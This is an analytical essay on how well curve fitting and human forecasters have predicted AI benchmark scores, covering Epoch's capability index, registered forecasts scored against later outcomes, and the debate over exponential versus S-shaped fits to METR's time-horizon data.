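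They also used synthetic data to test how quickly the method detects a change in the pace of progress. They simulated models whose capability suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast, tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and fitted a line with one bend to the recovered capabilities. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. But when they simulated no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed.

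The method raises so many false alarms that an alarm is only a reason to look more closely. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method detected every one, 60% of its alarms would still be false. On real data, the method located a bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 a year before it and 0.69 after, a ratio of 1.95 that was just below the threshold of 2.

### Objections to the index

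A single number for capability is hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff of combining many benchmarks, because the resulting index has no outside unit such as hours of human work.

A more serious objection is that the index assumes every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. This assumption determines what counts as an equal step. On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 90% is as big a gain in capability as going from 90% to 98.8%. On a straight line, the first gain is four and a half times the second. If the shape could differ between benchmarks, the scores would rank the models but not measure how far apart they are, and a statement such as "progress doubled in 2024" would have no clear meaning. The benchmarks also change over time, because researchers design them to separate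 the models of the day. If the new benchmarks of 2024 had differently shaped curves from older ones, the difference could appear in the fit as faster progress.

Ho and colleagues tested the S-curve assumption by replacing the curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two fit almost equally well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the S-curve, and a typical error of just under 10 points for both. They also refitted the model 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64.

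Other researchers get a similar ranking from different data. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents, fits a simpler statistical model of the same family to individual tasks. Across 74 AI models, its ranking has a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. This supports the order of Epoch's ranking but doesn't answer the objection about distances, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between models.

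The refit only partly answers the objection. The broad results hold under a different curve, but 1,324 scores are not enough to determine which curve is right. The choice of curve hardly matters for filling in a missing score in the middle of the range, but it matters a lot for forecasting saturation. For example, a benchmark at 50% that is gaining 40 points a year would reach 90% in 12 months and 97% in 14 months on a straight line. On a logistic curve with the same slope at the midpoint, it would take 16 months to reach 90% and 26 months to reach 97%.

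The choice of scale also affects whether two benchmarks seem to move together, which pooling relies on. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where a slope of 1 means that a gain on one benchmark goes with an equal gain on the other. The slope was 0.98 on the logit scale, 1.31 on raw percentages and 1.98 on logarithms of the scores. The logit result gives some support for pooling growth rates on that scale, but with six models the comparison could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from 1.

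### How much a few scores help

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) comes closest to measuring how error varies with the number of known scores, though it is about filling in missing scores. It uses public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover fewer than a quarter of the possible combinations. Its method, BenchPress, converts scores to logits and describes each model and benchmark by an average level plus two further factors. When half of each model's scores were hidden, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points.

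The paper tested seven ways of transforming the scores. At their best, the logit and the probit, a similar S-shaped transformation, both gave a median error of 4.62 points. Replacing each score with its rank on the benchmark gave 4.66, even though ranks discard the distances between scores. This agrees with the refit of Epoch's scale, which also indicated that filling in missing scores is a weak test of the assumed curve.

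In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, using only models released before each one. With one known score for the new model, the median error was 9.2 points. With five known scores it was 4.8, and with ten it was 2.6. Part of this improvement is automatic, because they count the known scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 21 scores, knowing ten makes nearly half the errors zero. This affects the figure for one known score least.

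Another test, closer to a forecaster's problem, varied the number of scores on the target benchmark. Removing three quarters of that benchmark's training scores made predictions for it significantly worse, as did removing other benchmarks whose scores correlated closely with its own. Removing all benchmarks on the same subject made no detectable difference, so a forecaster should choose benchmarks to pool by correlation rather than topic. Predictions for new models also got worse when the training data contained only old models.

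BenchPress predicts scores only for models that already exist, but a forecaster also has to predict how capable next year's model will be. Its errors are therefore better seen as a lower limit on the error of a pooled forecast, like the 6.8-point error that Pimpale and colleagues got when they supplied the true principal component.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a test in which an AI judge compared the written solutions of new and older models on questions that both had solved, to estimate how the new models would do on harder questions. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the squared error of these estimates was about a fifth of that from assuming no progress since the previous half-year. The method was less reliable over a longer period. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the assumption of no progress in four of ten half-year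 tests, and judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, when the trend lines also did poorly.

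## Forecasts registered in advance and later scored

Someone who runs a backtest already knows the outcome, and that knowledge can influence the choice of benchmark, curve or ceiling. A forecast published before the outcome avoids this problem. Few such forecasts are available to learn from, because each one takes as long to score as the period it covers. Most also come from people who adjusted a trend for what they knew about AI companies' plans, so their results are only indirect evidence about curve fitting.

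### Curve-based forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts are an exception because they came straight from fitted curves. After their backtest, the researchers applied the method they had chosen, predicting Elo from release date and then score from Elo, to three benchmarks for AI agents: SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and Cybench. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.

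They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example with better tools, better prompts or more computing time. The low forecasts use only scores from a simple setup, and the high ones add the best results on public leaderboards. The table compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's figures for the best scores at the end of 2025.

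| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 (five of seven tasks) |

The high forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The 54% and 55% forecasts can't fairly be scored the same way, because they assume a model with three basic tools and at most 50 messages per task. Scoring them would require running late-2025 models in that setup. RE-Bench has only a low-elicitation forecast, because METR supplied the scores and had not put much effort into elicitation. Better elicitation may therefore explain some of the 0.40 shortfall.

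The three misses are easier to compare in months. The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified rises from 87% in January 2026 to 90% around March, or about 0.15 logits a month. The forecast was 0.46 logits too high, which makes it about three months early. By the same calculation, the Cybench forecast was about six months late and the RE-Bench forecast about seventeen months late. These figures are rough, partly because the forecast dates are medians over many refitted curves.

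Nearly all the models behind the fits predate reasoning models, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low for that reason. This is consistent with the results on Cybench and RE-Bench but not on SWE-bench Verified. Elicitation may explain the difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple setup and 62.2% in the best public one, a gain of 1.2 logits with no change in the model. If some of the growth on the leaderboard came from programmers learning to get more out of existing models, a curve fitted to those scores would overestimate later growth. Much less of this work had been done on Cybench, which left more room for gains after the forecast.

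Later scores still depend on the test setup. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a February 2026 upgrade to Epoch's testing software and token limits significantly improved the results of the models it retested. A forecast of a score on an agent benchmark is therefore partly a forecast of how much effort people will put into getting good results from the models.

Pimpale and colleagues also gave 95% intervals for their forecast dates by randomly resampling their data points 10,000 times and refitting the curves. The interval for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified runs from October 2025 to September 2027. The frontier had not reached 90% by the end of 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 93.9%, according to *SWE-bench*, a page of notes on the benchmark. The frontier therefore passed 90% in 2026, inside the interval.

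The forecast interval for a score of 1 on RE-Bench, which matches a human expert's solution, runs from August 2025 to May 2033, with a central date of December 2026. Frontier models passed 1 by the end of 2025, about a year before the central date and close to the early end of the interval. Falling within a range of almost eight years is not much of a success, but the width fairly reflected the uncertainty of a fit to scores from only eight models.

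### A survey of 421 people

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey they ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. They asked participants to forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table gives the respondents' median forecasts and the outcomes from Epoch AI. OSWorld, the only benchmark in the table not introduced earlier, tests simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document.

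| Benchmark | Best score shown to early respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change from the starting scores in the table would have missed by 40. None of the five benchmarks was a year old when the survey opened, and FrontierMath had been out for less than a month, so a short data series doesn't always lead to a bad forecast, even a year ahead. The respondents could draw on progress on other benchmarks and on what they knew about companies' priorities, which a curve through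 two or three scores doesn't take into account.

Still, timing contributed a lot to the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and its reported score of about 24% replaced the old record of 2%. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped run the survey, ranks 138 people who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The median forecast was about 30 points too low in the first group and about 10 points too high in the second. The overall median happened to fall between the two, very close to the actual score.

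The new baseline was also too high. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, measured at most 18.7% for o3. An Epoch AI writer had expected well over 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% reasonable, since about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. Epoch AI later found so many errors in the problems that no model could have scored 75%, however good it was at mathematics.

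The RE-Bench result is less certain than a forecast error of 0.03 suggests. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, Epoch's estimate of the maximum, apparently without considering that the benchmark had a maximum.

On Cybench, the organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later found out that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The forecast of 62% is a rise of 1.11 logits from 35%. The same rise from 45% leads to 71%, so the outdated baseline could account for 9 of the 20 points by which the forecast was too low, if respondents would have predicted the same growth in logits from the higher score. Some of those who explained their forecasts also said they expected companies to hold back high scores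 on a hacking test to avoid scrutiny.

The OSWorld outcome is hard to interpret because the test changed during the forecast period. Its maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and kept editing the instructions afterwards, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. Some of the survey's forecast error could therefore come from the test becoming easier or harder.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals. These contained the outcome 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. The average is 81%, very close to the intended 80%. But the 684 intervals concern only five outcomes, so a different result on one benchmark would have made many of them wrong at once. The survey also covered the companies' revenue, where only 58% of the intervals contained the outcome.

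Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus answered the same questions. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* lists medians of 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 70.3% for Cybench and 70.8% for OSWorld, each based on forecasts from 8 to 12 people. These medians missed the actual scores by an average of 7 points, compared with 13 for the larger survey on the same three benchmarks. Metaculus lets people revise their forecasts, so this group may have had more recent information.

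### The MATH and MMLU contests

Forecasters did much worse in an earlier contest. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had released the MATH benchmark that January, asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the highest scores on four benchmarks as of the end of June in each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The best scores at the time were 6.9% on MATH and, according to Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper on the blog Planned Obsolescence, 44% on MMLU.

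For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual records were 50.3% and about 68%, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, but that limit does not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a team with a good track record and no such limit, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The score models reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

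The 50.3% result came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, when the previous record was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high, and people might remember the contest as an example of exaggerated hopes for AI. A score on a single date is a poor measure of a forecaster when the record can jump this much at once.

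A commenter on Steinhardt's article thought that the forecasters should have allowed for much higher scores, because only a couple of models had attempted MATH. The commenter suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks grew after release, such as LAMBADA, a word-prediction test on which the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Adding that rise, 2.5 logits, to the first MATH score gives 47%, which is close to the actual score. The commenter picked this example after the outcome, and a benchmark on which scores rose more slowly would have given a much lower forecast. But even one such case was a reason to give a score near 50% more than a negligible chance.

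Some forecasters did better in the next round. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023, when the records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) puts these results at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts, both close to the middle. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters also did well on MATH, but their MMLU forecasts were again far too low.

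Steinhardt looked at the overall trend on MATH, but also listed possible improvements and estimated what each would add, including about 5 points from training on more mathematics and 3 to 5 from better prompts. Together they made a gain of 14 points easy to imagine, and the actual gain was about 19. Steinhardt later found that the list had left out the additional general training data that bigger models would use. Because the record had just jumped from 7% to 50%, a forecaster had little trend to extrapolate, and a list of causes was a reasonable substitute.

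The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores longer-range forecasts from a 2022 tournament. In it, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) predicted AI progress, among many other things. Experts had assigned probabilities of 21% and 25% to the eventual results on MATH and MMLU, and superforecasters only 9% and 7%. Both groups also underestimated progress on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

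Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual participants did not beat a forecast of no change or simple trend extrapolation. Many of those questions concerned slow-moving or unlikely events outside AI, which simple rules tend to predict well, so this result does not show that extrapolation beats experts on AI benchmarks. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation either.

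### Forecasts for 2026

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined a panel run by the same institute in August 2025 and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had expected it to reach 97% only in 2030.

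The two outcomes come from different versions of the benchmark. The 40% is from the original, on which flawed problems limited models to about 57%. Todd does not name the version behind the 94%, but that score was impossible on the original, so it must come from the corrected version that Epoch AI released on 12 June 2026. If the flawed problems were no easier or harder than the rest, 32% on the original corresponds to about 56% on the corrected version, which reduces Todd's miss from 62 points to 38. The forecast was still much too low, since the best models passed 32% on the original a year earlier than forecast.

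Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, was also too low, as models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most other panel members had predicted even lower scores on both benchmarks. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were inside the stated intervals or still on course to be.

Todd gives two main reasons for the misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and many of the forecasts therefore fell halfway between the old and new trends. Todd had also been thinking in percentage points, which made a rise from 2% to 4% look much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, although the two are equal on a logarithmic scale.

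In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the year on Planned Obsolescence, including a top value of 169 for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top value was then 154 and had been growing by 15.5 a year, so the forecast was essentially a straight-line extrapolation. Cotra estimated that 169 would correspond to about 85% on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, but guessed that the actual score would be closer to 80% because progress slows as a benchmark saturates.

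Both figures were above what any model could score on the version that existed in January. If Todd's 94% refers to the same tiers, both were also too low for the corrected version, with more than three months of the year left. In a two-step forecast, even an accurate prediction of general capability can convert to the wrong score if the assumed ceiling is wrong.

Cotra had to revise another forecast within weeks. In January, extending the trend in METR's time horizon gave a little under 20 hours for the end of 2026, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for the previous record holder. In a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. But the 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra doubted that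 METR could build tasks hard enough to measure 100. The revision does not count as a scored miss.

Cotra also listed ten tasks, from playing Pokémon to planning a wedding, and gave the probability that AI would manage each by the end of the year. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than expected. AI was well ahead on mathematics but roughly on schedule for logistics and video. These judgements are weaker evidence than benchmark scores because the tasks are loosely defined and Cotra had a lot of help from AI models in making them.

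### Do the misses lean one way?

Forecasters have usually underestimated benchmark scores, with nine of twelve forecasts too low. The twelve are the five survey medians, the three forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues (with high elicitation where available) and the four Hypermind forecasts for June 2022. Two of the nine low forecasts, the survey's for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, were almost exactly right. If misses were independent and equally likely to be high or low, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The misses are not independent, since the same jump in AI capabilities can affect several benchmarks, so twelve forecasts are not enough to establish a general bias.

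Some forecasts have also erred in the other direction, by overestimating progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress. The Hypermind forecasters overestimated progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, a test of whether image classifiers withstand attempts to fool them. Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, was too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

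The clearest overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified, because several groups made it. The forecasts from the survey, Metaculus and the curve fit were all between 87% and 90% for the end of 2025. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, put the score at 85% by the middle of 2025. The best model at that time scored 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The group estimates that, across all the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025, real progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

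Survey respondents had sensible reasons to forecast a high score. AI companies were competing on this benchmark, reasoning models suited it, and scores were on the steep part of the S-curve. But flawed tasks made the highest scores harder to reach than they seemed. The score respondents expected was still attainable, though months later than they forecast. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, or about 470 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 in which OpenAI found serious flaws.

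Timing explains some of the pattern. Forecasts made shortly before a jump were far too low, as on MATH in 2021 and on FrontierMath before o3. Later forecasts for these two benchmarks were closer, and some were too high. Todd's forecast is a counterexample, since it came eight months after o3 and was still much too low. A forecaster who has just seen a jump cannot tell from one or two new scores whether growth will continue at the new rate or return to the old one. Todd's compromise between the two trends was a defensible central forecast, but its interval should also have included the score expected if the faster trend continued.

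## One short series, several curves: the dispute over METR's time horizons

Todd had to choose between an old rate of growth and a faster new one. Forecasters who use METR's time horizon also disagree about the type of curve. Some extend an exponential, some an S-curve, and some a curve that rises faster than any exponential. In early 2026 they all had much the same data, about fifteen record-setting models released over nearly seven years. Depending on the curve, the projected horizon for 2030 ranged from a few hours to more than a century.

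### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task on which it succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. (The model itself is usually several times faster.) METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It paid professionals to attempt the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Where it had no usable times, it relied on estimates. It then ran each model on the tasks and fitted the curve

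p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human time t, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When t = h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 25 minutes at 80%.

The time horizon has no ceiling, since tasks can be any length, but the task suite does. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). Once a model solves most of the long tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a few results. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of these long tasks. METR now warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements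 above 16 hours are unreliable.

### An exponential with a changing rate

The original paper found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The main strength of this result is that it covers horizons from a few seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a range so wide that errors in individual horizons hardly change the slope. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors points out that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

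The choice of starting date matters more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend on the larger suite.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row reuses old estimates for models from before 2023. The doubling time shortens as the starting date moves later, whereas exponential growth at a single rate would give the same doubling time in every row, apart from noise. The change of tasks also affected the doubling time, because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days.

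METR keeps the exponential curve because linear and hyperbolic curves fit the original data much worse. It rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing and because early data hardly determine the ceiling. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

Not everyone who accepts the faster recent rate expects it to last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary that puts recent growth at tenfold a year, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizable fraction of spending on compute.

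### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was released on 19 November 2025. The estimated midpoint was 6 June 2025, close to the end of the data, where such estimates tend to fall. METR's paper had put the midpoint of such a curve far in the future.

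The best evidence for their reading is the series from 2025. On the old suite, the record horizons were 56 minutes in February, 94 in April, 109 in July, 138 in August and 173 in November. This growth looks closer to linear than exponential. A straight line through the first and last points misses the other three by 6 to 16 minutes, while an exponential through the same two points misses them by 10 to 26. An S-curve would look roughly linear around its middle. But the measurements are too noisy for this to be strong evidence. The 95% interval for the November figure runs from 81 to 411 minutes.

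Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why growth might have looked exponential up to now. They split a model's horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B is the capability of the base model, R is the contribution of reasoning (zero for models that don't reason), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. B and R each follow their own S-curve over time. Because the parts multiply, a new technology can keep the total rising steeply as an older one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then at a gradually falling rate, and flattens after the last component passes its midpoint. Their fit puts the midpoint for base models at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, progress would then level off.

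The paper compares the fits by their mean squared error on the same horizons used to fit them. The square roots, in minutes, are easier to read:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
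| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

This is weak evidence for the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve by minimising errors in minutes, the measure used in the table. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so that being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. In minutes, even a tenfold error on GPT-2 adds almost nothing to the total, and the ranking depends on the last few models. The bottom row shows how much the method of fitting matters. The model in that row becomes a plain exponential like METR's when its reasoning part is set to zero, so it could have matched METR's error of 18 minutes. Its error was 54 minutes because the researchers fitted it to success on individual tasks instead. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that their models have more parameters.

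Neither minutes nor their logarithms are a natural unit of capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Equal steps on Epoch's index may not be equal gains in capability either, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends this objection to every measure of AI. Unequal steps may be a problem for forecasting what AI will be able to do, though not for forecasting the horizon itself.

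Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they conclude that the increase "is not exponential" but plateauing or possibly linear, which is a stronger claim than fifteen data points can support.

### Growth that keeps speeding up

If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. Two main arguments support expecting this. One is that a sufficiently general AI could complete a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. The METR author quoted above considers this a good argument that growth will eventually speed up. The other is that AI increasingly does AI research, so better models help produce the next ones sooner.

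A small assumption about the speed-up has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose the next doubling takes D days and each later one takes a fraction r less time than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

D + D(1 − r) + D(1 − r)² + … = D/r

With D = 131 days and r = 10%, the horizon becomes infinite in 3.6 years. With r = 5% it takes 7.2 years, and with r = 0 the horizon never becomes infinite. The existing data are hardly enough to distinguish these cases. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 the horizon doubled about six and a half times, so at r = 5% the doubling time would have shrunk by 28%. METR's interval for the average doubling time over the same period is wider than that change. According to the same METR author, changing one parameter of this kind in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

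The blogger titotal objected to the project's earlier forecasts, arguing that many curves pass through the same points, so a good fit is little reason to choose one of them. The blogger also calculated that, with the project's median settings, AI could at some stage go from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff could hardly change much in that time. Members of the project accepted some of titotal's corrections but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

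A later reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, supports titotal's general point. It finds that four trends in ability fit METR's task results about equally well. The dates below are the average forecasts for when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, a threshold associated with the AI Futures Project's automated coder.

| Trend | One month | 125 years |
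|---|---|---|
| Exponential horizon | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve in ability | almost never | almost never |

A commenter replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the early models badly. When refitted to all available models, the four curves still fitted about equally well. All the smooth curves fitted somewhat poorly around the first reasoning models, where the trend bends.

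That bend could also explain the shrinking doubling times, if growth sped up once when reasoning models arrived and then continued at a new constant rate. Trends fitted from later starting dates would then show shorter doubling times, as in METR's re-estimate, even if the next doubling is no faster than the last. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of capability, but those measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well.

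The project's current argument relies less on the shape of the past curve. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. The estimate was based on METR's assessment that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If the estimate is right, it is evidence of a mechanism for further acceleration, which a curve fit can't provide, but it doesn't show how quickly that mechanism will strengthen.

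### What the next models ruled out

Scott Alexander's May 2026 critique, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, gives the S-curve forecast "first place" among misidentified sigmoids, because the next model released after the analysis did not fit the curve. Alexander accepts that growth must stop eventually, as it did with the airspeed record. The record rose through several generations of engine, each with its own limit, and then stalled at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to build the next one. This is close to Ge and colleagues' picture of stacked technologies, but they and Alexander disagree about whether the next breakthrough will come in time.

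METR's measurements allow a rough check of the size of the miss. The single S-curve's midpoint falls between o3 and Grok 4, which had time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes in METR's old estimates. The curve's ceiling is twice its level at the midpoint, or about 3.4 hours. The table compares this ceiling with three exponential forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early February 2026.

| Forecast | Starting point | Horizon in early February 2026 |
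|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | fit to models up to November 2025 | below 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | 3.1 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | Claude Opus 4.5, 5.3 hours | 8.0 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | Claude Opus 4.5, 5.3 hours | 9.6 hours |

METR's estimate was 12 hours, which prompted Cotra (2026) to revise a forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. This particular S-curve was wrong within months, because its ceiling is well below even 5.3 hours, the lower end of the estimate's interval. Part of the gap could come from METR's change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but the same increase would only just bring the ceiling up to the lower end of the interval.

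But extending METR's original seven-month exponential from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives an even lower figure than the S-curve's ceiling. The uncertainty in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon could raise that forecast to about 5.5 hours, barely inside the interval. So the result that refuted the S-curve is also poor evidence for the original exponential. It fits the faster exponentials, but it can't distinguish a doubling time of 131 days from one of 89, or either of them from a curve that keeps accelerating.

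Claude Opus 4.5 is a weaker test of the S-curve than it looks. METR first estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, above the curve's ceiling. That estimate had been listed for seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, so they could have tested their curve against it. But the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so a true value below 3.4 hours was quite possible. The interval spans three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the seven-month rate. Errors for different models are partly correlated, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest. Even so, the METR author declined to guess whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5.

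Forecasts of accelerating growth have missed too. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* noted that one faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. METR's figure for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in a reply to the reanalysis of the four trends, was 42 minutes. The line was nearly six times too high, though it came from a simplified version of the project's model. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having thought it plausible that the 50% horizon would reach 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over a quarter of that. These misses count against particular fast curves, but a curve that accelerates later or more gently could still be right.

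By contrast, adding the models of early 2026 hardly changed METR's fitted exponential. Poleg, using METR's results up to April 2026, lists a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, almost the same as January's 131. This is the best evidence that assuming the recent rate would stay constant gave a good short-term forecast.

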